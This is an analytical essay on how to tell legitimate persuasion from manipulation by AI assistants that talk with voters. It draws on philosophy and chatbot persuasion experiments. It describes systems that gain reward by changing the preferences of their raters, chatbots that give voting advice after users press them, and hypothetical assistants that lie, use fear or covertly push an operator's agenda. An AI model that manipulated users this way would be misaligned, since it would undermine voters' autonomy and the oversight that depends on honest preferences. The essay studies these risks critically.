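# Telling persuasion from manipulation when AI systems influence voters

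## Why judging AI by what voters want requires a test for manipulation

Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and most people presume it is wrong. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong and how to recognise it. Their disagreement matters in practice now that AI systems talk with large numbers of voters. People commonly judge these systems by whether they serve what the public wants, but that standard fails if the systems can also change what the public wants.

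Voters already ask chatbots political questions. In a survey before the November 2026 midterm elections, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that one in seven British voters was open to letting a chatbot help decide their vote in the May 2026 local elections, and that nearly 5 percent had already done so. Chatbots tend to give voting advice if users persist. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters posed as three invented New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, including the excuse that the voter was in a hurry, every one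 except Google's Gemini produced a list of candidates to match the voter's stated views.

OpenAI's election policy, which NPR quotes, describes ChatGPT as "designed to avoid behavior that would manipulate a user". Checking a promise like that requires a way to tell manipulation from ordinary persuasion. We would need one even if no company had promised anything, because the standard people use to judge these systems has a flaw.

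### The circularity

The flaw takes four lines to state.

1. People judge an AI system by whether it serves what the public wants.
2. The system changes what the public wants.
3. The judges consult the public's wants as they stand after the change.
4. So the system can pass by changing the public, whether or not it has served anyone.

The first premise describes common practice. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), most work on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people would wish, treats the task as "preference matching", in which researchers collect people's judgments of a system's behaviour and train the system to score well on them. Democratic theory has a similar idea, that governments should respond to what citizens want, and it faced the same problem before chatbots existed. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic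 Representation*, describes political scientists who expect governments to be responsive and then find that citizens' preferences depend on the context in which they form. The second premise can be tested, and experiments have found that chatbots do change political opinions, by amounts that vary widely.

The third premise is easy to miss, since people who say "what the public wants" seldom add a date. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the date back in. They start from the usual mathematical model of an AI system that takes a series of actions and collects a reward for each, and they let the reward depend on the "cognitive state" of the person doing the rating, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the rating. Write R(a, θ) for the rating that a person in state θ gives to action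 a. If the person rates each action as it happens, the system's total is

R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + R(a₃, θ₃) + …

and each action can alter the θ that comes next. The system therefore has two ways to raise its total. It can choose actions that the person rates highly, or it can turn the person into someone who gives higher ratings.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates the idea and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later exposure at +100. His ratings total zero after two steps and +100 after three, so for any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him. They also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and no way back from the second to the first. If the highest long-run average reward available after the change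 exceeds the highest available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by making the change. Training the system on Bob's ratings is enough for this to happen, even if nobody wants him converted.

They suggest that the same model could describe a whole collective, with θ standing for its aggregated preferences. If so, the circularity bears on some of people's largest hopes for AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that humans could lose influence over their own institutions in small steps, ends with the question of whether those institutions will remain "meaningfully guided by human values and preferences". The word "meaningfully" matters because a society could follow its preferences exactly even after AI systems had determined what they were.

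### One referendum, six assistants

In a hypothetical referendum, a large part of the electorate uses the same AI assistant in the months before the vote. By polling day, these users' average support for the measure is 52 on a 0–100 scale. Judging by similar people who did not use the assistant, it would otherwise have been 48. If the assistant favours the measure, it agrees with the average view its users now hold, but not with the one they would have held without it.

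How the assistant produced those 4 points can vary:

| Version | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| A | Gives accurate, balanced evidence about the measure when users ask for it |
| B | Gives accurate facts, but only those that favour one side |
| C | Makes false claims about the measure |
| D | Uses fear, guilt and false urgency |
| E | Slips accurate arguments for the measure into chats about unrelated matters, on the undisclosed instruction of an operator (the business that deploys the assistant) |
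| F | Leans towards the measure because its training rewarded replies that users liked, though nobody intended the lean |

Almost everyone would accept A's 4 points and object to C's. The other cases are harder to judge, and they are plausible. NPR reports that campaigns now write web pages for chatbots to pick up and repeat, so something like B can happen without any decision by the company that runs the chatbot. Erikson points out that a chatbot's owner could choose to promote certain parties through it, which is close to E. In a case like F, researchers who tested chatbots during a 2026 election in Hungary found heavily lopsided voting advice and no sign that anyone had arranged it.

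### Three ways out

One response to the circularity is to judge the assistant by what voters wanted before it reached them. Carroll and colleagues show that this has two problems. The first, which they call lock-in, is that the system can have a reason to keep people as they were. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when someone records his preferences, a system that serves those preferences should keep him that way, and pull him back if he later drifts out of his beliefs. The second is that the system can still have an incentive to change what people want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but a life of poetry would make him averse to it. To serve his original ambition, the system has to change him into a person who regrets it.

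Going back to voters' earlier preferences also has a more ordinary problem in a referendum, because voters are supposed to learn things during a campaign. Suppose a voter supports the measure in spring because she thinks it will pay for the local hospital, then finds out in summer that it won't. The standard would still treat her spring opinion as what she wants. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists the transformation of preferences as one of the qualities that distinguish democratic deliberation from merely adding preferences up, but this standard doesn't allow for preferences to change. Many voters will also have had no opinion in spring, so they have no earlier preference to go back to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the worry that when people have not yet formed a preference between social arrangements, an AI system might steer them towards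 whichever one it rates as best.

A second response accepts changes in voters' preferences, except for the part the AI caused. Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing someone if the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have developed had the system done nothing. They then examine a rule that forbids any such difference, and in most of their examples the only policy that satisfies it is to do nothing. Applied to the referendum, the rule excludes both version A and version C. A voter who learned the measure's true cost from the assistant would be counted as though she still had it wrong, while her neighbour, who read the same figure in a newspaper, would count in full, and it is hard to see why the two should be treated differently.

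It is also unclear what would count as doing nothing. An assistant that refuses to discuss the referendum sends its users to other sources, and that has effects too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that systems which structure interaction are never neutral, and adds that respectable institutions shape preferences on purpose: schools cultivate tolerance and civic participation, and public health bodies try to make people want to stop smoking. If all of that is legitimate, an AI system does nothing wrong merely by shaping a preference.

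Carroll and colleagues offer a less strict rule, under which a system may influence a person as long as every version of that person, before and after the change, rates the outcome at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. A tutor or a therapy chatbot might satisfy this rule. In a contested referendum, it would permit very little influence, because a voter who came to support the measure would usually disagree with their earlier self about whether the change was good.

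The remaining option is to discount the illegitimate changes and count the others. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) draws a similar line for people whose moral judgments shift over time, and argues that one has to understand the mechanism behind a shift before deciding whether an AI system should follow it. Carroll and colleagues show why. They keep the mathematics of the Bob example the same and change only the story, and under some of the new stories the influence looks welcome. So the numbers alone are not enough to tell whether a change was legitimate. Likewise, a pollster would see 4 points in all six versions of the referendum.

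This third option avoids the absurdities of the other two, but it requires someone to decide which changes are illegitimate, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concedes that it is not obvious how. When nobody has used threats, manipulation is the natural candidate for what makes a change illegitimate. That only helps if there is a criterion for manipulation, meaning a rule that distinguishes it from legitimate influence.

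### Influence, persuasion, coercion, manipulation

Influence, in the broadest sense, is any effect one party has on another's beliefs, preferences, emotions or choices. This is close to the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) begins from this definition, under which both a good argument and a gun can give A power over B.

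Rational persuasion influences people by offering reasons and evidence they can assess. Coercion works by force or threat, and on one account cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, it involves incentives so strong that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. None of the six assistants coerces anybody. Manipulation lies somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, and is presumed to be wrong.

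Manipulation doesn't seem to include all non-rational influence, so identifying it seems to require a further criterion. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify, and a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet may tell a smoker nothing new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both look like non-rational influence, but neither is an obvious case of manipulation. Noggle notes that people also use the word for tactics such as redrawing electoral districts, which change people's situation without influencing their minds. Psychological manipulation is the kind at issue here, because an assistant that talks to voters influences their minds.

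The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions that a theory of manipulation must answer: which forms of influence are manipulative (the identification question), and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). Hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. A milder view is that it is always wrong to some degree (*pro tanto*), but other considerations can outweigh that wrong. For example, if only a manipulative trick will stop a friend from texting an abusive former partner, the trick may be justified, though it would have been better to reason with her. A still milder view is that manipulation is presumed wrong (*prima facie*), but the presumption fails altogether in some settings, such as bluffing in poker. The philosopher Marcia Baron combines the last two views, holding that the presumption sometimes fails and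 that, where it holds, the wrong can still be outweighed.

Suppose the measure in the referendum really would save lives, and the assistant in version D frightened people into supporting it. On the combined view, the fear and false urgency still count against the assistant unless something about the setting cancels the presumption that such tactics are wrong. It is hard to see how a referendum campaign could cancel it the way a poker game does. The lives saved might outweigh the wrong, but the tactic would still be manipulation.

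Confusing whether an influence is manipulative with whether it is wrong leads to two problems. If manipulation covers everything between coercion and rational persuasion, and is always wrong, then only rational persuasion is ever permissible, which few would accept. If an influence is called manipulative only after someone has decided that it was wrong, the label adds nothing to that judgment. For reasons like these, the philosopher Allen Wood prefers a sense of "manipulation" without built-in disapproval, so that the word picks out objective facts to which a moral argument can then appeal. Others, including Baron, think a good theory has to explain the ordinary disapproval. A test for AI systems can draw on both views by presuming that manipulation is wrong but defining it by facts that people who disagree about the referendum could check.

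### What a usable criterion has to do

A criterion could be good philosophy and still be no help to anyone who has to judge the assistant. Five demands seem reasonable.

The test should make few mistakes in either direction. A false positive condemns legitimate influence and so discounts voters who have simply learned something. A false negative passes manipulation as legitimate, which brings back the circularity of judging AI by preferences it has manipulated. Versions A and C provide a rough first check, since a criterion that condemns A or clears C is doubtful whatever its other merits. Versions B, E and F are less useful here because people's intuitions about them differ, so a criterion's verdicts on them need supporting arguments.

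The test should also rest on evidence that someone could collect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in real life, suggests what that evidence might look like. Its instructions for classifying conversations separate distorted values from values that a user has genuinely refined. They allow a "yes" for distortion only where there is explicit evidence that something the AI said or did caused the change. For example, a user might later describe feeling "talked into" a moral position, or adopt the AI's moral framing wholesale and later reject it. If the link to the AI is unclear, the answer must be "unknown" or "no". These rules help avoid false positives, but they depend on users noticing what happened and later objecting to it, so they miss voters who never noticed and voters who noticed but didn't mind.

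Another problem is taking sides. If an investigator has to know how the referendum should turn out before she can find manipulation, the losing camp will have no reason to accept her finding. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that picks one set of preferences as correct and judges everything by it, and they note that this choice is itself normative. Public health bodies can defend making that choice about smoking, where misinformation and addiction have plainly influenced what people want, but no comparable agreement exists about a live ballot question. Even version C runs into this problem with forecasts. Anyone can look up the current tax rate, but the measure's effect on rents in ten years is part of what the two camps are arguing about.

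The criterion must also apply when nobody can tell what the system was trying to do, or whether it was trying to do anything. Many philosophical accounts describe the manipulator's aims, and their stock example is Iago, who knows what he is doing to Othello. An AI system's aims can be harder to establish. For its Hungarian tests, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe built voter profiles from the positions of the five parties on the national ballot. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90 percent of the tests that used a detailed profile built to match it, but recognised views aligned with the rival party Fidesz much more consistently. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate engineering. Gaps in the training data, safety filters and the speed of Tisza's rise after 2024 could have contributed.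 A criterion based on intent could not settle such a case unless someone guessed at the intent.

Finally, a criterion should work for a whole electorate as well as for one conversation. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2025 that four chatbots steered voters to just two parties in 56 percent of interactions, Digital Trends reports, although by Erikson's count 15 parties were in the running. Any one of those recommendations might have been defensible for the voter who received it, and the skew appears only in the total. Erikson also foresees campaigns using chatbots to present different messages and values to narrowly targeted groups. Each group might hear nothing false, and only someone who had read all the conversations would see the contradiction. Large effects on a few people can also disappear in an average. If nine users in ten got version A and did not move, while the tenth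 got version C and moved by 40 points, the average would still be 4 points.

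## Manipulation as bypassing reason

Rational persuasion gives people reasons to assess, so a natural view is that manipulation bypasses this assessment. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes this as the dominant view among philosophers, though he rejects it. The view would suit someone judging an AI system, because they could examine how voters came to change their minds without first deciding which side of a referendum deserved to win. But "bypassing reason" can mean several things, and whether a system's influence counts as manipulation depends heavily on which one is meant.

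### What "bypassing" could mean

On the most literal reading, a manipulative influence never enters the person's deliberation. The usual examples are hypnosis, conditioning and subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice supposedly makes people want a drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of these techniques, but they show what a complete bypass would look like. The philosopher Alfred Mele gives another example in a thought experiment. A dean who wants an academic called Beth to work harder hires psychologists, who brainwash her into industriousness and erase the values that held her back.

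The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a looser reading, in which coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On this reading, the person does deliberate, but something other than a reason changes the decision.

People can also deliberate without examining what is influencing them. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 percent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 percent die. A patient may think hard about the figure and never suspect that the wording made a difference. On this view, manipulation is influence that people don't consciously examine.

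### Too strict or too loose

The literal reading misses most of what people call manipulation. Someone being guilt-tripped usually knows it and thinks about it a lot. Peer pressure requires deliberation, because the target has to work out what friends will say. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that looks through a user's purchases and says the user should be ashamed of ordering a certain meal. The user reads the message and considers it, so it hasn't literally bypassed deliberation. The same would be true of almost anything a chatbot does with text, because people read and think about what it writes. Nearly every political chatbot would therefore count as non-manipulative under this criterion.

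If any non-rational influence counts as manipulation instead, the definition covers guilt trips, but also the photographs on cigarette packets and appeals to the Golden Rule that ask people to imagine being on the receiving end. It could also cover the ways people ordinarily decide how to vote. Most voters can't check a budget forecast, so they take the word of someone they trust. Others follow the recommendation of a union or party whose record they know, which is a sensible shortcut for a person with a job and children. If reasoning means weighing the evidence oneself, neither group has decided by reasoning.

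A defender could answer that trusting a reliable source is itself rational. That seems right, but it leaves open when trust is rational, and people who rely on an AI assistant are a hard case. They may have good reason to trust it about recipes and tax forms but no idea whether it is reliable about a referendum.

One argument for the loose reading is safety. Klenk discusses a 2021 paper in which Kenton and colleagues adopted a broad definition of manipulation, reasoning that the more a definition covers, the safer the resulting design. They conceded that it might be too broad, and Klenk thinks such definitions overburden designers and blur what manipulation is. In an election, a broad definition would also produce more false positives.

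The other way to soften the loose reading is to count some emotions as rational. Fear can be the right response to a danger, so the cigarette packet is no longer a problem. But we then have to say which emotional appeals are rational, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this is close to the question the account was supposed to answer.

### Fear in a campaign

Two American television advertisements show how hard that question is. The Daisy ad, from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 campaign against Barry Goldwater, showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voiceover insinuated that Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. The Willie Horton ad, from the 1988 race between George Bush and Michael Dukakis, featured an African American murderer who committed further violent crimes while on leave from prison under a Massachusetts programme that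 operated when Dukakis was governor. Noggle notes that people often cite both ads as examples of manipulation.

Neither ad literally bypassed thought, since each required viewers to draw a conclusion about something that matters in a president. A candidate's readiness to use nuclear weapons is an excellent reason to vote for or against him, and a governor's record on prisons is at least relevant. The ads are suspicious because of how much fear they added to these points. In the Horton case, the man's race was no reason to vote against Dukakis, even if it contributed to the ad's effect.

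Yet many of Churchill's wartime speeches also aimed to stir emotion, and Noggle finds it implausible that this made them manipulative. So an emotional appeal can't be manipulative just because it is emotional. One explanation is that Britain really was in danger, so the emotion fitted the facts, but that explanation is no longer about bypassing reason. The bypassing account has to distinguish emotions that crowd out thought from those that don't. In Gorin's example of emotion crowding out thought, officials use a compliant media to frighten the public before they push a security bill that will tighten their grip on power. Frightened citizens give safety too much weight and fail to consider what else the bill would do. The Daisy ad interfered with its viewers' reasoning if it affected them in this way, but not if it only reminded them of something important, and we can't tell which it did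 from the film alone.

The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose work Noggle describes, looks at the speaker instead. By his test, an emotional appeal is not manipulative if the speaker feels the emotion and feels it for the same reason the listener is supposed to. A politician fails if he tells voters to fear immigrants as criminals when his own worry is that immigrants will vote for the other party. The test might separate Churchill from a cynic, but it is little help with a chatbot, which may feel no emotions. If it feels none, no emotional appeal it makes could pass, including a plain warning about a flood.

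Dowding also asks persuaders to aim at finding the truth together or reaching a real agreement, and hardly any campaign does that. The political theorist Nathaniel Klemp, whom Noggle cites on the two ads, allows for ordinary campaigning with a category he calls strategic persuasion. It lies between manipulation and persuasion in which people try to understand one another. Strategic persuaders choose their words to win, but they leave listeners' capacity to choose intact. The category is useful because it means a speech isn't manipulative merely because the speaker wanted votes. But applying it requires a way to tell when the capacity to choose is intact, so the difficulty with the Daisy ad remains.

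### Manipulating with sound arguments

So far the difficulty has been saying which non-rational influences are manipulative, but Gorin argues that entirely rational influences can be manipulative too.

In the main example, Jacques believes that life would have no meaning without God, and that he would then have no reason to go on living. He also believes in God, so he is content to live. His cousin James stands to inherit money when Jacques dies. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, hoping Jacques will kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts them, and kills himself.

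Gorin understands people's rational capacities as the abilities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against their values, adjust to new information and act on the result. Jacques used all of these abilities, and James needed him to. If James manipulated him, manipulation doesn't have to bypass or damage reason.

One reply is that James did something wicked that wasn't manipulation. The older text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the example is a problem for the bypassing account only if we accept that James's conduct was manipulative. If a lecturer with no interest in the inheritance had given Jacques the same arguments, few people would say she had manipulated him, although his reasoning would have been the same. A defender of the bypassing account can conclude that the wrong lies in James's malice and not in anything he did to Jacques's mind, but Gorin's supporters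 can conclude that manipulation depends partly on the manipulator, so the example alone doesn't decide between them.

Another reply defines the purpose of reason differently. Jacques's reason worked perfectly if it only had to help him pursue his aims given what he already believed. But if reason should lead people to do what they really have reason to do, his failed, because he should never have thought that life without God was worthless. On this view, James exploited a mistake that Jacques had already made.

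Gorin answers with cases in which the people being influenced do the right thing for the right reasons. In one, a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. Until then he gives her good advice and sound arguments to win her trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. In another, a presidential candidate, Green, cares only about global warming. On every other issue she adopts whatever policies are popular and argues for them well. She wins, then pursues an environmental programme that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were correct. He still thinks that both the man and Green acted manipulatively.

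These cases are less convincing than James and Jacques. Green's voters had good reasons to like her other policies, but her plans for the environment gave them a reason to vote against her, so if she played those plans down, she did impair their reasoning. The would-be liar hid only his intention, and it is not obvious that he had manipulated anyone before he lied. But the wider view of reason is hard to apply in politics, because an investigator would have to know what voters really had reason to do, which in a referendum means knowing which side was right.

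Some recent accounts drop the word "bypass" but keep the idea that manipulation is bad for reasoning. Jason Hanna describes manipulation, or at least some types of it, as the intentional use of non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. On Renzo's account, manipulators use the target's rational faculties, which fits the case of Jacques better than the idea that they bypass those faculties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many notions of a reason (moral or prudential, objective or subjective), and that nobody can properly assess these accounts until their defenders say which they mean.

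### What evidence would show bypassing

All these accounts make claims about the mental process by which a message changes someone's mind, which polls before and after the message don't reveal. An experiment can come closer by changing parts of the message and testing whether the effect remains. The best-known attempt with political chatbots is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025).

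Before elections in three countries, Lin and colleagues asked people to rate themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for one leading candidate) to 100 (strongly for the other). Each person then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, and rated themselves again. In the United States, the conversation took about eight minutes. The researchers gave the chatbot the person's preferred candidate and the issue or, for some American participants, the personal quality they cared about most, and instructed it to be positive, respectful and fact-based.

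The table gives the gap, in points, between people who had talked to the two opposing chatbots, adjusted for where they started.

| Election | Participants | Gap with ordinary instructions | Gap when chatbots had to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canadian federal, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | about 4.2 |
| Polish presidential, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | about 2.2 |

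The gap compares two chatbots arguing opposite sides, so it does not measure how far either one moved people by itself. The American figure is small, as one might expect in a contest between two of the best-known politicians in the world. Chatbots had much more influence on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. In a further experiment with about 500 people, they argued for or against the measure. Among people without strong views, those who heard the case for it ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against. Among strong opponents, those whose chatbot argued for the measure ended up 14.8 points more favourable than those whose chatbot argued only that cats are better than dogs.

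The researchers measured persistence only in the US presidential experiment, where 84 percent of participants answered again more than a month later. On average, people kept about a third of their initial shift, or a quarter if everyone who didn't return went back to their old view. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate, which follows individuals whose views had moved, is correlational. When they compared the groups that had talked to the two chatbots, the remaining gap in candidate preference was about a quarter of the original and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some of the effect probably lasted, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the immediate shift. Even a lasting change would not prove that people had thought carefully, since people can also remember an advertising jingle for more than a month.

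### Taking the facts away

The fact-removal test bears most directly on bypassing. *Nature*'s published referee reports on the manuscript, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), help explain why the test matters. The first version they discuss had only American data, and its conclusions about which strategies worked were based on the ones the chatbots happened to use. One referee objected that this evidence was only correlational and asked for an experiment that assigned strategies at random. Two others, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, pointed out that it was hardly a discovery that the chatbots were polite and relied on facts, because they had been prompted to do both.

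In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues assigned strategies at random. They required some chatbots to keep their remarks general and avoid facts, counterevidence, critical thinking and any other reason-based strategy. These chatbots resorted to metaphor, and one compared the Canadian Liberal leader, Mark Carney, to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener. Two language models rated these conversations as containing less evidence and fewer attempts to make people reflect or to answer objections in advance.

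As the table shows, the restriction removed nearly three-fifths of the effect in Canada and almost four-fifths in Poland. The restricted chatbots kept their aim, friendly tone and knowledge of the voter, so these cannot explain most of the original shift. In a separate Polish test, chatbots that ignored the voter's own concerns were about as persuasive as those that tailored their messages. Most of the effect therefore depended on content that a person could, in principle, assess. This is evidence that the chatbots did not bypass voters' reason completely or work mainly through charm.

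The results for stated votes were less consistent. The restriction cut the effect on support for Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, from 9.8 percentage points to 2.9, but the drop for Carney was smaller and less certain. In Poland, the restriction made no detectable difference to how people said they would vote in the first round.

The test doesn't show that the voters reasoned well. The instructions removed facts and arguments together, and probably made the conversations duller, so it's unclear which change mattered. More importantly, facts can persuade people who don't assess them. A chatbot that gives six statistics about housing sounds knowledgeable, and a voter may defer to it just because of that. One referee similarly suggested that people might be more persuaded by an AI system because they see it as more objective than a human. If voters do defer in this way, removing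 the facts would weaken the effect even if nobody had checked them.

The participants may also have had little reason to be wary. According to the paper's supplementary material, the American participants heard beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and learned at the end that it had instructions to persuade them, although Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A referee also remarked that a claim's accuracy did not seem to predict its persuasive success in the early data. If participants had checked the claims carefully, accurate ones should have been more persuasive.

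A sharper experiment would keep the number of facts constant and vary their relevance to the question. If weak or irrelevant facts moved people as far as good ones, voters would be responding to the appearance of evidence. Existing studies give only hints. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that drew people into thinking an issue through, and these were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. That could mean the generic message had already made people think, or that thinking had little to do with the change in their views. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was used to correct people's economic misconceptions, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. They may have been scrutinizing the source, but partisans who dismiss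 anything from the other side would produce the same result without considering the argument.

### Applying it to the six assistants

The literal reading fails because it implies that none of the six assistants in the referendum example is manipulative, since none bypasses deliberation completely. Even version C, which makes false claims, would not count as manipulative.

If manipulation means influence by non-rational means, version D is the clearest case, because guilt and false urgency are poor guides to voting on a ballot measure. Fear is harder to classify. If the measure really would close a hospital, an assistant that frightened people about it might be closer to Churchill than to Gorin's officials. Version A rightly doesn't count as manipulation under this definition. Version B doesn't count either, because each of its facts is a reason, even though the selection is slanted. Version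 C is a problem for the definition, because people who hear a false claim about the measure's cost can reason from it without error, and the lie works only because they do. To condemn C, a defender of the definition has to say that a lie damages reasoning by giving it a false premise. That is plausible, but the objection is then to the false belief, and the idea of bypassing reason adds little.

If bypassing reason means that the voter did not consciously check the influence, then whether an assistant manipulated someone depends on the voter as much as on the assistant. Someone who asks about a train timetable and also gets an argument for the measure, as in version E, may absorb the argument without examining it. But many people would accept version A's balanced evidence just as passively. On this reading, version A would manipulate trusting users but not sceptical ones, even though the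 assistant treated them all alike.

If bypassing depends only on how an influence works, we can judge version F by what its replies contain, without establishing what the assistant or its developer intended. This is an advantage of the account over definitions that include intention, such as Hanna and Renzo's.

The fact-removal test could be run on all six, since it needs only two sets of instructions and enough volunteers. Without facts and arguments, the effects of A, B, C and E should mostly disappear while much of D's should remain, so the test would be useful for identifying D. But it would also group the assistant that lies with the one that gives balanced evidence, because a false claim that voters believe influences them in the same way as a true one.

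## Manipulation as exploiting biases and weaknesses

It is difficult to specify which emotions and habits of thought bypass reason. The exploitation account starts instead from the ways psychologists have found that people predictably misjudge things. On this account, a manipulator uses one of these weaknesses to get a result. This is convenient for testing AI systems, because testers can list the techniques in advance and search a system's replies for them. Google DeepMind did this in a study of more than 10,000 people, and the results suggest that we learn rather little about why people changed their minds by finding the techniques.

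### From a "supposed weakness" to cognitive bias

The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed an early version in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first proposed that one person attempts to manipulate another if and only if he tries to influence her behaviour "by means of deception or pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness". He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when it targets a supposed weakness that will leave her unable to resist, so his final definition includes only deception and playing on a supposed weakness. Under this definition, a canvasser who phones a voter every evening because he thinks she can't bear to refuse people is attempting to manipulate her. The weakness only has to be "supposed", so this is true even if he is wrong about her.

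El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, offer a definition for AI systems. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It reaches users in a way that is likely to convince them to form, reinforce or change a belief, preference or behaviour.
2. It does this by "exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information".
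3. The way it does this is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a cognitive bias is a systematic error that comes from relying on one. For example, people tend to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. If a council spent 100 million two years ago, 120 million last year and 110 million this year, an assistant could call this year's budget a cut from last year or a rise from two years ago, and calling it a cut would probably bother people more.

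Both definitions treat falsehood separately, since a lie can fool someone who has no particular weakness. Only Rudinow's requires an attempt, and it may be unclear whether an AI system is attempting anything. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues depends only on what an output is likely to do, so we can apply it without knowing the system's aim.

### Everyone's biases and one person's weakness

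The definitions also differ over whose weakness counts. Rudinow's concerns the weaknesses of a particular target, whereas cognitive biases affect nearly everybody. An assistant that calls the budget a cut is exploiting a general bias, but one that learns a user is anxious and then dwells on danger is exploiting her own anxiety.

El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself, because a good argument often has to be about the listener's own life, but they worry that it makes other techniques work better. For instance, an AI system might identify highly neurotic users and send them frightening messages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that financial, social or emotional desperation may also make pressure harder to resist, and that gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own judgment, can create the weakness that the next attempt exploits. EU law has a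 separate rule on exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty.

An investigator can often tell from a reply's text that it exploits a general bias. To tell whether it exploits one person's weakness, she would have to read the earlier conversation, because the same sentence might be harmless to anyone else. "Your mother would have wanted you to vote for this" is a weak argument to most people, but it exploits the grief of a user who told the assistant about their mother's funeral last week. The investigator could also run an experiment in which the assistant has users' psychological profiles in half of the conversations, and check whether anxious users change their views more when it has them. The Polish experiment in which tailoring made little difference to persuasion doesn't settle whether this would happen, because its chatbots tailored their messages to voters' political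 concerns, such as housing, and not to their psychological weaknesses.

### Can framing be innocent?

The debate about nudges is a good test of the exploitation account. A nudge, as Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term, is a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately adds to a decision to help people choose better. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level is nudging customers. Many nudges rely on the same biases that a dishonest salesman would use, so the exploitation account seems to count the manager as a manipulator.

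Some defenders of nudging reply that framing is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate still has to say one of them first. Similarly, an assistant that answers a question about the referendum must begin with some argument, and whatever comes first can act as an anchor, information that people then rely on too heavily. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of the topics an AI system raises when a user asks for the "most important" political questions.

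The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this defence with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He notices a rival for the job and bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what Jones did. Similarly, voters will always encounter some framing, but an assistant's operator can't use that to excuse a frame chosen to sway them.

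The Jones story shows that the excuse fails, but not that all deliberate framing is manipulative. A surgeon who chooses the more reassuring figure for a frightened patient may not be wronging anybody, whereas Jones wrongs his rival by making him late for the interview. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

Unlike a cafeteria, an assistant can randomise the order of the arguments for each user. The first argument would still act as an anchor for each voter, but the effects would roughly cancel out across the electorate. If the developer knew that the order moved votes and kept one that favoured the measure, saying that something had to come first would be a poor defence.

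### A bias is a departure from some standard

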